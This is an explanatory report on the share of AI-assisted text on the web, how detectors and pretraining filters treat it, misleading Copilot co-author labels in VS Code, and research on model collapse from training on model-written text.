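A detector has little evidence of AI use when a model supplied only a few words. If a writer accepts a six-word suggestion in a 300-word post, 98% of the words are still the writer's own. Most detectors also need a minimum length of text, which for Open Pangram is 50 words.

AI editing also leaves different traces from AI generation. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) measured 14 features of style in human texts, texts generated by eight models, and about 273,000 AI edits of human texts. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human ones, by two standard deviations on average. They also had higher entropy, meaning that their word use was spread more evenly instead of concentrated on a few words. Using these features, a simple program could tell generated from human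 text, usually with more than 90% accuracy.

Edited texts had only slightly more varied vocabulary than the originals, and their entropy was lower. The clearest sign of editing was a change in lexical density, the proportion of words that carry content, but this measure is of little use for recognising generated text. A detector trained only on fully generated text may therefore learn the wrong signs for recognising edited text. Shan and colleagues found that neural detectors trained to recognise editing were considerably better at telling whether a model had edited a text.

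Visokay and colleagues also tested their detectors on 258 English texts that people had written together with a model. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%. But the model had written more than three-quarters of the words in the typical text. When it had written less than a quarter of the words, the Pangram detectors flagged as few as a quarter of the texts.

Detectors also miss AI help that doesn't show up in the wording, such as the outlining that Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) mentions. Estimates of AI writing on the web therefore probably miss much of what inline suggestions contribute.

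### Where AI text is most common

The share of pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. The table shows Visokay and colleagues' estimates for August 2026 by type of page.

| Type of page | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| On the most central websites | 11.6% |
| On the least central websites | 27.5% |
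| In English only | 32.8% |
| In English and another language | 20.2% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com addresses | 29.5% |
| On .org addresses | 14.6% |
| On .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| On .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The researchers sorted websites into six groups by how central they are, using PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. The most central group has about 900 sites, including those of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The least central group contains 90% of websites, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two least central groups held about 70% of pages and accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

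These differences do not fully explain one another. Adjusting central and peripheral sites to have the same mix of languages, lengths and address types hardly changed the gap between them. The same adjustment narrowed the gap between .com and .gov pages only from 24 points to 19. The gap between English-only pages and pages with no English is less certain, because it depends on the weak detection rate for other languages. It ranged from about 15 to 20 points across the versions of the analysis that assumed a single shift in error rates.

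AI text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones, so humans may have written a smaller share of the web's words than of its pages. Some of the difference may come from the method, because detectors tend to miss more AI text on short pages and the analysis assumed the same detection rate at every length.

People probably encounter AI text less often than a count of pages suggests. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time on the most central websites, which hold only about 4% of the pages. But search engines do lead people to AI text. In 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to guides. About two-thirds of the searches returned at least one mostly machine-written website in the top 20 results.

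### All pages and new pages

An estimate of how much of the web is written with AI can cover all the pages online at a given time (the stock) or only recently published ones (the flow). The stock includes years of older writing, so its AI share changes more slowly. Suppose a collection starts with no AI text, publishers replace a fifth of its pages at random each year, and half of the new pages contain AI text. The share of the whole collection containing AI text would be 10% after one year, 18% after two and about 24% after three. At that point, it would be correct to estimate the AI share as half of new pages or about a quarter of all pages.

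Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, analyzed 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. They found signs of AI writing on 10% of the pages from July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. Only 10–15% of pages carried a publication date in their code, so the 35% figure may not represent all recent pages.

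In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the Internet Archive to study web pages soon after they appeared. They took up to 10,000 addresses for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, with no more than one from any website, and tested the longest paragraph on each page for AI writing. By mid-2025, about 35% of the new pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

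The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by the marketing firm Graphite. Graphite collected about 55,000 English articles and lists from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three detectors. About half of the articles published in early 2026 were primarily AI-generated, a share that had barely changed since early 2025.

Newspapers use much less AI than this. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, tested 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Their detector classified 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

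| Study | What it counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters, in any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per website | Mid-2025 | 35% |
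| Graphite | New English articles, if mostly AI | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | New articles in American newspapers | Summer 2025 | 9% |

### Why the estimates differ

The widest gap is between the estimates from Graphite and from Russell and colleagues, who both studied new articles. Graphite's figure was more than five times as high, even though it used a stricter definition and counted an article only if AI wrote most of the text. The most likely reason is that they sampled different kinds of publishers. Graphite's random sample includes articles that companies publish to attract visitors from search engines, while Russell and colleagues studied newspapers, which employ editors and have reputations to protect. Among newspapers, the share was also higher at those with a circulation below 100,000 (9.3%) than at larger ones (1.7%).

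Dolezal and colleagues gave a one-person website the same weight as a huge one. Small sites contain more AI text, so the study's figure is probably higher than a random sample of new pages would give.

The disagreement between Visokay and colleagues and Bestvater and colleagues is harder to explain. Both used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages from the summer of 2026, but their estimates for English-only pages were 33% and 10%, respectively. Much of the gap comes from which pages they included. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which make up about 58% of the archive. If none of the shorter pages contained AI text, their estimate would fall to 19% of all English pages. Bestvater and colleagues also used text files that include menus and footers, which dilute any AI text on the page.

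Visokay and colleagues calculate that, without their length requirement and text cleaning, their detector would flag roughly 13–19% of English pages. That range is still above Pew Research Center's 10%, although they describe it as bracketing that figure. Part of the remaining gap may come from how the two teams set the detector's threshold. Pew chose one that brought its results close to those of Pangram's commercial model, and did not correct for errors.

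The studies are also less independent than they seem. Visokay, Bestvater, Dolezal, Russell and their colleagues all relied mainly on detectors from Pangram, where some of Russell's coauthors work. Any weakness common to those detectors would affect all of these estimates. Graphite's results offer some reassurance, because detectors from two other companies showed a similar trend.

The most puzzling difference is in recent growth. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles levelled off in early 2025, just when Visokay and colleagues found the AI share of all pages starting to rise faster. In the example collection, which replaces a fifth of its pages each year, a constant AI share of new pages makes the overall share grow more slowly each year, by 10 points in the first year, 8 in the second and about 6 in the third. A plateau in new articles therefore can't by itself explain faster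 growth across all pages.

AI text may have kept spreading on pages that Graphite left out, such as shop listings and business home pages. Publishers may also have begun replacing old pages faster. Or the acceleration may be partly a measurement error. When Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate keep changing in their pilot, the late rise disappeared and the AI share fell towards the end. The overall rise since 2022 is well established, but the recent acceleration is less certain.

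### How much of the rise could come from defaults

None of these estimates shows how AI text got onto a page. Visokay and colleagues count a page the same way whether its owner accepted an AI rewrite of one paragraph, pasted in an answer from ChatGPT, or ran a program that published articles in bulk.

Defaults in email programs can explain very little of the rise, because people mostly use those programs for private messages, which crawlers don't collect. And Google's decision to turn on "Help me write" for all adult Workspace users came in November 2026, three months after the last snapshot. Any effect of defaults on the web so far must have come mainly from tools that people use to write public text, such as website builders, blogging platforms and online marketplaces.

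Automated publishing is the main rival explanation. He and Govindan looked for websites whose text is mostly machine-written, with little human input. They scored 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and trained a classifier to identify these sites from the pattern of scores. In their sample from Common Crawl, the share of such sites rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026.

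The method rarely classifies human text as machine-written just because AI has edited it. He and Govindan tested it on 328 websites whose human text they had asked models to polish, and it misclassified at most three in each trial. The growth they found therefore comes largely from text that models generated. Machine-written sites were also more likely than others to sell something, and many shared an owner. Dolezal and colleagues likewise suggest that money drives most of the growth in AI text, though they did not test this.

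The detector and the sample both give reason for caution about the 20.9% figure. Binoculars performed poorly on the pages that Visokay and colleagues studied, and He and Govindan consider their figure a minimum because the detector misses text from the newest models. He and Govindan also kept only sites with at least 15 long pages of prose, less than a tenth of the sites they started with, which favors prolific publishers over small businesses with a handful of pages.

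Russell and colleagues detected AI in more than 15% of articles in newspapers owned by Boone Newsmedia, but in under 1% of articles in those owned by Hearst. For weather reports at Advance Publications, the figure was 81%. Journalists at these companies presumably use much the same email and word-processing software, so its default settings are unlikely to explain such large differences. Company policy and automated weather reports are better explanations.

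The distinction between defaults and automated publishing is not always clear. To build test sites, He and Govindan typed a name and a short description into Wix's AI website builder, which generated the home page and other standard pages. A dog walker who does the same gets a machine-written website just by following the product's steps. A company that runs hundreds of sites for advertising income may use similar software, but it would probably generate its text another way if the software stopped doing so. A detector can't distinguish the dog walker's site from the company's, but changing the default would probably affect only the dog walker's.

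Dolezal and colleagues found that AI web pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. They found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and similarity in style. The similarity in meaning could come from the models, or from AI pages more often belonging to businesses that sell similar things.

The contribution of defaults is uncertain because no study has measured two numbers for the web. The first, *a*, is the share of AI pages whose AI text came from a tool that was on by default. The second, *b*, is the share of those pages that would have had no AI text if the tool had been off. If the number of pages stays the same, defaults account for a × b of the rise in the AI share. Visokay and colleagues estimate that this share rose by 21.7 percentage points between December 2021 and August 2026. Defaults account for about 2 of those points if *a*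 and *b* are both 30%, and about 8 if both are 60%.

Detectors may undercount texts that mix human and AI writing. Pangram labelled only 1.9% of the articles in Graphite's sample as AI-assisted, but Graphite did not test its detectors on AI drafts that people had edited. A detector may label a lightly edited AI draft as AI and a human text with a few accepted AI suggestions as human.

### What data would separate the causes

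Word-level detection could distinguish AI-edited pages from AI-generated ones. Bao and colleagues' detector scored 0.92 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy when sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. Its estimate of AI involvement rose when a model edited a text further, fell when people edited AI text, and barely changed when people edited human text. Visokay and colleagues plan to release the text of their sampled pages, so other researchers could run such a detector on it. This would show how common each kind of page is, but not which tools people used.

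Companies that run publishing platforms have much better data. For each published page, they could report the default setting and how much suggested text remained. These records would include short accepted suggestions that detectors miss. They would not include text pasted from a separate chatbot, so researchers would still need detectors to estimate the total amount of AI text.

Outside researchers could estimate the effect of a default without the companies' help if a platform changed its default on a known date. The code of many web pages includes the name of the software that built them, and new Common Crawl snapshots appear about once a month. Suppose the share of new pages with AI text rose from 12% to 20% on a blogging platform that turned its AI tool on by default, and from 12% to 17% on a similar platform that made no change. The default would then account for about 3 of the 8 points,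 if the two platforms would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers would also need to check that the first platform had not improved its AI tool at the same time, since companies often release a better model and a new default together.

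## Which web text reaches a training set

Most pages in Common Crawl never reach a language model. Ettinger and colleagues began building Olmo 3 with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots, none later than December 2024. Only 3.15 billion, about one in 80, contributed text to the pretraining mix. An AI writing tool can therefore influence later models by changing a page's chances of selection as well as its words. No published study appears to have run versions of the same posts written with and without AI help through a pipeline, but the open pipelines' rules are documented well enough to show, for most steps, whether AI help raises or lowers a post's chances.

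| Stage of the Olmo 3 pipeline | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Documents collected from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on spam, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final mix, after weighting by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

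### One post on its way through

Suppose the resident who complained about the library puts a 200-word post on a personal blog. Compare a version the resident typed alone, with a few misspellings and some sentences in Spanish, with one that an AI tool has rewritten in standard English. A crawler can collect either version, and the program that strips out menus and advertisements treats them alike.

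The next step filters pages with simple rules, which slightly favor the AI version. For FineWeb, an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) compared more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse set of pages, then kept the three rules that most improved the benchmark scores of small test models. One rule drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, and another if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Paragraphs from a chatbot pass both easily, though a list of short bullet points might not. Pipelines also drop very short pages, so a tool that lengthens short texts, as the job-post tool did, will bring some of them above the minimum length.

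The language filter could matter more. FineWeb keeps a page only if a classifier gives it a score of at least 0.65 for English. The resident's mix of English and Spanish might score below that, while the AI rewrite would not. Either version would be unlikely to reach a training set if it were posted as a comment under someone else's article. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that only 5.5% of pages with comments passed the rules, language filter and quality filter taken from the Olmo 3 pipeline.

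Removing duplicates does little to AI text unless it is nearly identical. FineWeb's program breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of 8. It treats two pages as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints match in any group. If *s* is the similarity between the two sets of sequences, the chance of this is:

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

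The chance of a match is 56% when the similarity *s* is 0.7 and 98.8% when it is 0.85. The two AI rewrites of the library complaints, which differed only in their last word, contain nine different five-word sequences between them and share seven. Their similarity is therefore 0.78, which gives an 87% chance of a match. But if each sentence were in a 200-word post whose other words were different, the similarity would be about 0.02 and the chance effectively zero. Duplicate removal therefore can't undo the convergence that AI tools cause, because it catches copies and AI-assisted posts mostly resemble one another without being copies.

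Olmo's pipeline keeps the page with the latest crawl date from each group of near-copies. As a result, if a website owner uses AI to lightly edit an old page, the edited version can replace the human original in the training set.

### Quality filters trained on chatbot answers

AI help seems most likely to matter at the quality filter. Many open pipelines use a small classifier trained on examples of good text and ordinary web text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the good examples in the influential DataComp-LM project came from a synthetic collection of instructions and answers and from popular answers in a Reddit community that explains things simply. The classifier scores a page by its resemblance to these examples. Ettinger and colleagues used the same two sources and added two collections of chatbot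 conversations. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a pipeline with a second classifier, trained partly on synthetic text.

A page can therefore score higher for reading like a chatbot's answer, which should help the AI version of the resident's post. Correct spelling and clear structure probably help too. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) examined the pages with the highest and lowest scores and found well-structured text at the top and poorly written or uninformative text at the bottom.

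There is some direct evidence that these filters let AI text through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that learned quality classifiers failed to separate generated from genuine content, and scored some of the generated content higher. The test used text from tools that website owners deploy against AI crawlers, which is very different from a blog post whose writer accepted a few AI suggestions.

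Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, grouped YouTube comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and ran them through a typical set of filters. The filters kept the most text from two groups: human comments from 2018 and 2019, and AI comments from several models that each wrote about a different aspect of the video. They removed more of the less varied AI comments, probably because this pipeline also removed documents with similar meanings. Quality scores varied more among human comments than among AI comments, which clustered in the middle.

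If coauthored posts behave the same way, AI help may lift weak writing out of the bottom of the ranking without moving much of it to the top. In the Olmo example that drops the bottom 40% of text and repeats the top 5% seven times, AI help would get a clumsy post into the training set, but it might push an excellent one out of the top 5%, so that it is no longer repeated. Testing this would take little work, because the Olmo classifier is public and several studies of AI editing have matching essays from before and after the edit.

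Classifiers can also learn accidental features of their examples. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), one classifier gave higher scores to shorter texts because its good examples happened to be short. A tool that lengthens a post would lower the post's score under that filter, even if it improved the prose.

FineWeb-Edu is a stricter selection from FineWeb. Llama 3 rated the educational value of about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller program was trained to predict those ratings. The rating instructions favour a clear and consistent writing style but also require material worth teaching, so both versions of the library complaint would probably score below the required 3. The filter removed 92% of FineWeb, and an even higher share of its business, entertainment and travel pages. AI text is most common on commercial sites, so an educational filter could reduce the overall share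 of AI text even if it favours AI-edited pages over others on the same subject.

Filters can reduce the variety of training text even when nobody has used AI to write it. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, for a model trained on FineWeb and one trained on its filtered subset, FineWeb-Edu. Perplexity on tweets in African American English was 247 for the FineWeb model and 575 for the FineWeb-Edu model. On tweets by white users, it was 99 and 192. An AI tool that standardises people's English might get more of their posts past a filter like this, but with less of their own language in them.

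These filters may matter less as computing power grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that, with enough computation, a model trained on raw Common Crawl would outperform models trained on filtered versions. But this could take as many as 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and the paper predicts that filtering will stay important where computation is scarce.

### Signs of AI text in the later crawls

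Hugging Face's *FineWeb* checked whether AI text was already reaching the training set by counting seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until the spring 2023 snapshot and then rose steeply.

The team had also trained two small models on text from each of the 96 snapshots, 192 models in total, and those trained on the most recent snapshots were among the best. This suggests that the AI text did no drastic harm. But the snapshots also differed in other ways that the team could not explain, and those differences could easily hide a small harm from AI text.

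The benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, so the scores would not have revealed a narrower range of styles or opinions. Hugging Face later described the result as "no degradation", which is stronger than the original conclusion. The first account said the effect on much larger training runs was unclear.

### Routes around the public web

Text can also reach developers without a crawler. A platform can license its archive, as Reddit did with Google and OpenAI in 2024. A company can train on what people write in its own products if its terms and the user's settings allow it, as Anthropic does with chats.

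A person using a writing tool can therefore have two default settings, one for whether the tool is on and one for whether the company may train on the resulting text.

| | Training use on | Training use off |
|---|---|---|
| **Writing tool on** | The company may receive coauthored text and a record of which suggestions the person accepted | The company receives nothing for training by this route |
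| **Writing tool off** | The company may receive text the person wrote alone | The company receives nothing for training by this route |

A writing tool's training-use setting doesn't stop a crawler from collecting a post once it is public. For instance, turning off training use in a word processor won't protect a paragraph that its author then pastes into an open blog.

People who are wary of AI seem likely to turn off both the writing tool and training use, so the text a platform collects for training may contain a smaller share of unaided writing than the platform as a whole. Suppose a platform has 100 equally active writers and both settings start on, then 20 people turn off the tool and 20 turn off training use. If the choices are unrelated, 80 people supply text and 16 of them write without the tool. If the same 20 people turn off both, everyone who supplies text has the tool on.

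Records of accepted and rejected suggestions are useful to developers because post-training often uses pairs of better and worse answers. A company could treat an accepted suggestion as the better one. But Bhat and colleagues found in interviews that writers sometimes accept suggestions just to save effort, so a model trained on these records could learn to produce text that writers found convenient but didn't prefer.

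The same record shows exactly which words the model supplied, so a developer could use it to keep only the words that people typed themselves. But that information is usually lost when the text leaves the editor.

### Synthetic text that developers choose

Developers often make synthetic data by having a model rephrase existing web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes the field's shift from quantity to quality as the supply of web text levels off. Strict filters make the shortage worse. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) write in *Nemotron-CC* that filters like FineWeb-Edu's discard about 90% of the data, which leaves too little for long training runs. Their dataset combines several classifiers, relaxes some simple filtering rules and adds rephrased text.

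*Recycling the Web* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes an improved version of each page the filters have discarded. The filters could discard the resident's misspelled post, and an AI rewrite of it could then enter the training set. Making every writing tool opt-in would not prevent this, because no writing tool or default setting is involved.

The share of synthetic text varies widely between training recipes. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) finds, from more than 1,000 trained models, that a good share for rephrased text settles at around 30%. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* lists large-scale synthetic data as one of four main sources for its 20.7 trillion tokens, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents an entirely synthetic recipe. Shares in post-training can also be high. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes the Llama 3 developers as writing that "most of our training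 data is model-generated", in a passage about the examples and ratings used after pretraining.

The text these recipes categorize as web text can include synthetic text. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists web text and synthetic data separately in a corpus of about 8.2 trillion tokens. But its English web text comes mainly from a later version of Nemotron-CC, a dataset whose original version already included rephrased pages.

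In Olmo 3's training data, the AI text included by accident could rival the synthetic text added on purpose in volume. Its developers added between 50 and 100 billion tokens from synthetic sources after pretraining. The pretraining mix contains 4.51 trillion tokens of web text, so if models wrote 2% of it, that would be another 90 billion. The actual share is unknown. Estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply that about 11% of eligible pages contained AI text in January 2025, shortly after Olmo 3's last web snapshot, but most of its snapshots are older and contain far less.

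Even in equal amounts, the synthetic text and the accidental AI text could influence a model differently. The Olmo team chose its synthetic text to improve particular skills and used it near the end of training, while the accidental text is scattered through trillions of other tokens. Olmo's copy of Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.04% of the mix, dates from March 2023, and its arXiv papers date from April 2023, so both sources contain almost no AI text of either kind.

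### When Copilot became a coauthor by default

Developers could separate accidental AI text from human writing if the AI text were reliably labeled. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, provided an example in 2026 of how a default can make such labels unreliable. Programmers save their work in "commits", each with a short message, and a line beginning "Co-authored-by" in that message credits another contributor. It's FOSS's *Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author* reports that in March the editor gained a setting, off by default, that credits Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, when a commit includes AI-generated code.

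In April, Microsoft turned on the "Co-authored-by: Copilot" line by default. It then appeared on some commits that people had written entirely without Copilot, including commits by people who had disabled the assistant.

Other labels were technically correct but misleading. In *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, a programmer posting as adithyassekhar complained of getting the label without using Copilot, then traced it to an inline suggestion that had fixed a typo. Another commenter got it after autocomplete changed one variable name. Because the same label covers both a corrected typo and a fully generated program, a later developer can learn very little about the code from it.

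Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that the person who approved the original change said a bug, not the backlash, had prompted the reversal. Its headline quotes a user who feared that the label would make programmers appear to be using AI tools their employers had not approved.

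Now that the setting is off by default, human commits no longer get false labels, but AI-assisted commits get no label unless the programmer turns the setting on. Few programmers are likely to do so if a label can get them into trouble at work.

### What false and missing labels do to a filter

False and missing labels damage training data in different ways. The table shows what happens when a developer who wants to train only on human writing discards every labelled post from a set of 1,000, of which 200 are AI-assisted.

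| Labels | Human posts lost | AI-assisted posts kept | AI share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| False on 10% of human posts | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| Missing from half of AI-assisted posts | 0 | 100 | 11% |
| Both errors | 80 | 100 | 12% |

Human writing that is falsely labeled as AI text gets filtered out, which may be acceptable if there is plenty of it. The loss is more serious if the errors mostly affect one group, such as people who accept spelling corrections because they are writing in a second language. AI text that lacks a label stays in a collection that the developer believes is human.

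If the developer trains a detector on these labels, the detector also learns their errors. It learns to classify some human writing as AI-generated because of false labels, and some AI-generated writing as human because of missing ones. Detectors already make both kinds of mistake, so the developer can't easily use them to find the wrong labels.

Even an accurate authorship label may be lost before the text reaches a training set. Text extraction keeps the main text of a page and discards most of its code, along with any record of authorship stored there. Filters may also remove a notice such as "Written with AI assistance" at the foot of every post, because it looks like the standard wording they delete. FineWeb's published records include each page's text, web address, crawl date and language score, but no field for how the author wrote the text. A Copilot label is in the commit message,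 so anyone who collects only the code files loses it.

A watermark, which is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, would survive extraction because it is part of the text. But a detector needs a fairly long passage to find the pattern, and rewriting weakens it. A watermark could therefore help identify a page that someone published straight from a chatbot, but a six-word suggestion accepted mid-sentence is too short to carry one.

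## What happens when models train on text that models helped write

Some coauthored text will end up in the training data of later models. Many researchers fear that this will lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones. But almost all the experiments use text that models generated without human help, which is a more extreme case than a web that includes accepted suggestions and edited drafts.

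### How rare cases disappear

Collapse begins because a finite sample leaves things out. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of someone who rolls a fair die ten times without getting a 2, then reweights the die to match those rolls. The new die will never land on 2. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one of the six numbers about 73% of the time.

The same thing happens with text. Suppose one in every 1,000 posts about libraries mentions borrowing seeds, and a model learns this frequency exactly. If it writes 1,000 new posts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions seeds. A second model that learns only from those posts will have no evidence that libraries lend seeds. Seeds might instead come up three times by chance, and the next model would then mention them more often. A later round can reverse that increase, but a topic that has dropped to zero cannot return, so rare topics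 disappear one after another.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe two further sources of error. A model may be too simple to represent the text it learns from, and the training procedure may not find the best version of the model. Each model's mistakes become part of the next one's training data. Models lose rare cases in early collapse, and by late collapse their output barely resembles the original text and often varies much less.

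In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) analysed simple models that only reproduce word frequencies. They found that the number of rounds of training a word survives is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A word that occurs 20 times should therefore last about twice as long as one that occurs 10 times.

### The Wikipedia experiment

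The paper by Shumailov and colleagues, published in *Nature* in July 2024, is the best-known demonstration of model collapse. The researchers further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token stretch of the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next model on that collection, had it write another, and repeated the process.

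Each model was given the same passage about medieval church towers to continue. The first model wrote a muddled paragraph about church architecture. The generation 5 model listed languages into which something had been translated, and the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

When the researchers kept none of the original articles, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Those models also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so keeping some original articles may not explain the whole difference. In both versions, later models' output became narrower and less accurate. They wrote more of what the first model would have considered likely, along with some passages that it would never have produced.

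The team generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the decline. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling words according to their probabilities, so rare wording could drop out even when a model had learned it. Inline suggestions presumably have a similar bias, since a tool that offers a single completion will usually offer a likely one.

### Replacing old text or adding to it

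In the Wikipedia experiment, each artificial collection replaced most or all of the earlier text. On the web, new pages join old ones, and developers keep their earlier crawls. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping the earlier text changes the result. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size.

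When the team replaced the old stories with new ones, each generation of models predicted the original kind of story less well. When the team kept the old stories and added the new ones, later models did as well as the first or better. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain this, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the team replaced the old stories with an ever larger number of new ones.

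The same paper explains the result with a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is E, the error of the nth model is:

replacing: E × n

adding: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By round n, the latest batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise adds 1/n² to the squared error.

| Model | Error if new data replace old | Error if new data join old | Original share when data accumulate |
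|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 × E | 1 × E | 100% |
| 2nd | 2 × E | 1.25 × E | 50% |
| 10th | 10 × E | 1.55 × E | 10% |
| 100th | 100 × E | 1.63 × E | 1% |

By the hundredth model, only 1% of the accumulated data is original, but the error has barely changed since the tenth model. So a falling share of human data does not by itself make models useless.

The evidence on variety is less reassuring. In a test with pictures of faces, image models trained on accumulating data still produced major differences such as gender, but stopped producing finer details such as glasses. Average error can stay within limits while such details disappear. The language experiment can't show what happens to the variety of human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories.

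### The dispute over small amounts of AI text

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a gloomier conclusion. In their mathematical analysis, even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, collecting more data eventually stops helping. For a simple model with plenty of training data, the error is approximately:

error = σ²d/n + p²c²

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* is the number of features in each example, σ² is the amount of random noise, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² measures how much the synthetic data differ from the real data. A larger training set shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can't fall below *p*²*c*².

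That floor may be too low to notice. It depends on the square of the synthetic share, so at 1% it is 625 times lower than at 25% and 10,000 times lower than for purely synthetic data. In the team's test with small language models and children's stories, mixing in AI text made the models improve more slowly as data was added. The researchers predicted that the improvement would eventually stop.

In this theory, "synthetic" means any data that differ systematically from the model's test data. A post with one phrase suggested by AI would differ very little from its unassisted version, while a lightly edited AI draft could differ a lot. Human writing from one community could also count as synthetic if the test used another community's writing. The harm comes from the mismatch, so the theory gives no reason to treat all coauthored text alike.

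Developers' experience also suggests that some AI text is useful. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that training data with around 30% rephrased text worked well, and that share is far above 1%. But the study trained each model for a single round, so it could not detect losses that build up over several generations.

Dohmatob and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error can stop growing from one generation to the next and still be impossible to remove by collecting more data. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions across 28 papers. In one earlier study, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, while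 Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped increasing.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that AI text on the web is unlikely to ruin future models, since developers keep old data, collect more and improve their filters. They expect models to lose some rare material, but can't estimate how much or how fast. They acknowledge that research on accumulating data has focused on average error and has not established what happens to rare cases. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the paper's assessment of them is not independent.

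Its argument about timing has the same limitation. In the simplest mathematical model, the number of rounds before only one outcome remains grows with the amount of data. With a quadrillion or so tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse begin. But Suresh and colleagues' result implies that a word occurring only ten times in that text could disappear far sooner.

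### Filters and reviewers in recent experiments

Newer experiments use larger models and test whether selecting the better output prevents the decline. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran ten rounds with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have about 7 billion parameters each. In each round, a model wrote 50,000 passages to train the next one. They kept all the passages, a random 70%, or the 70% that a separate model rated best. That model judged whether a reader could find facts in a passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether its meaning survived in a summary.

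One measure was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Someone who stopped after three rounds would have concluded that the language was becoming more orderly. Only the quality filter sustained the score, which discarding text at random failed to do. This suggests that people could slow some kinds of decline by rejecting confusing suggestions, although orderly sentences can still be very similar to each other.

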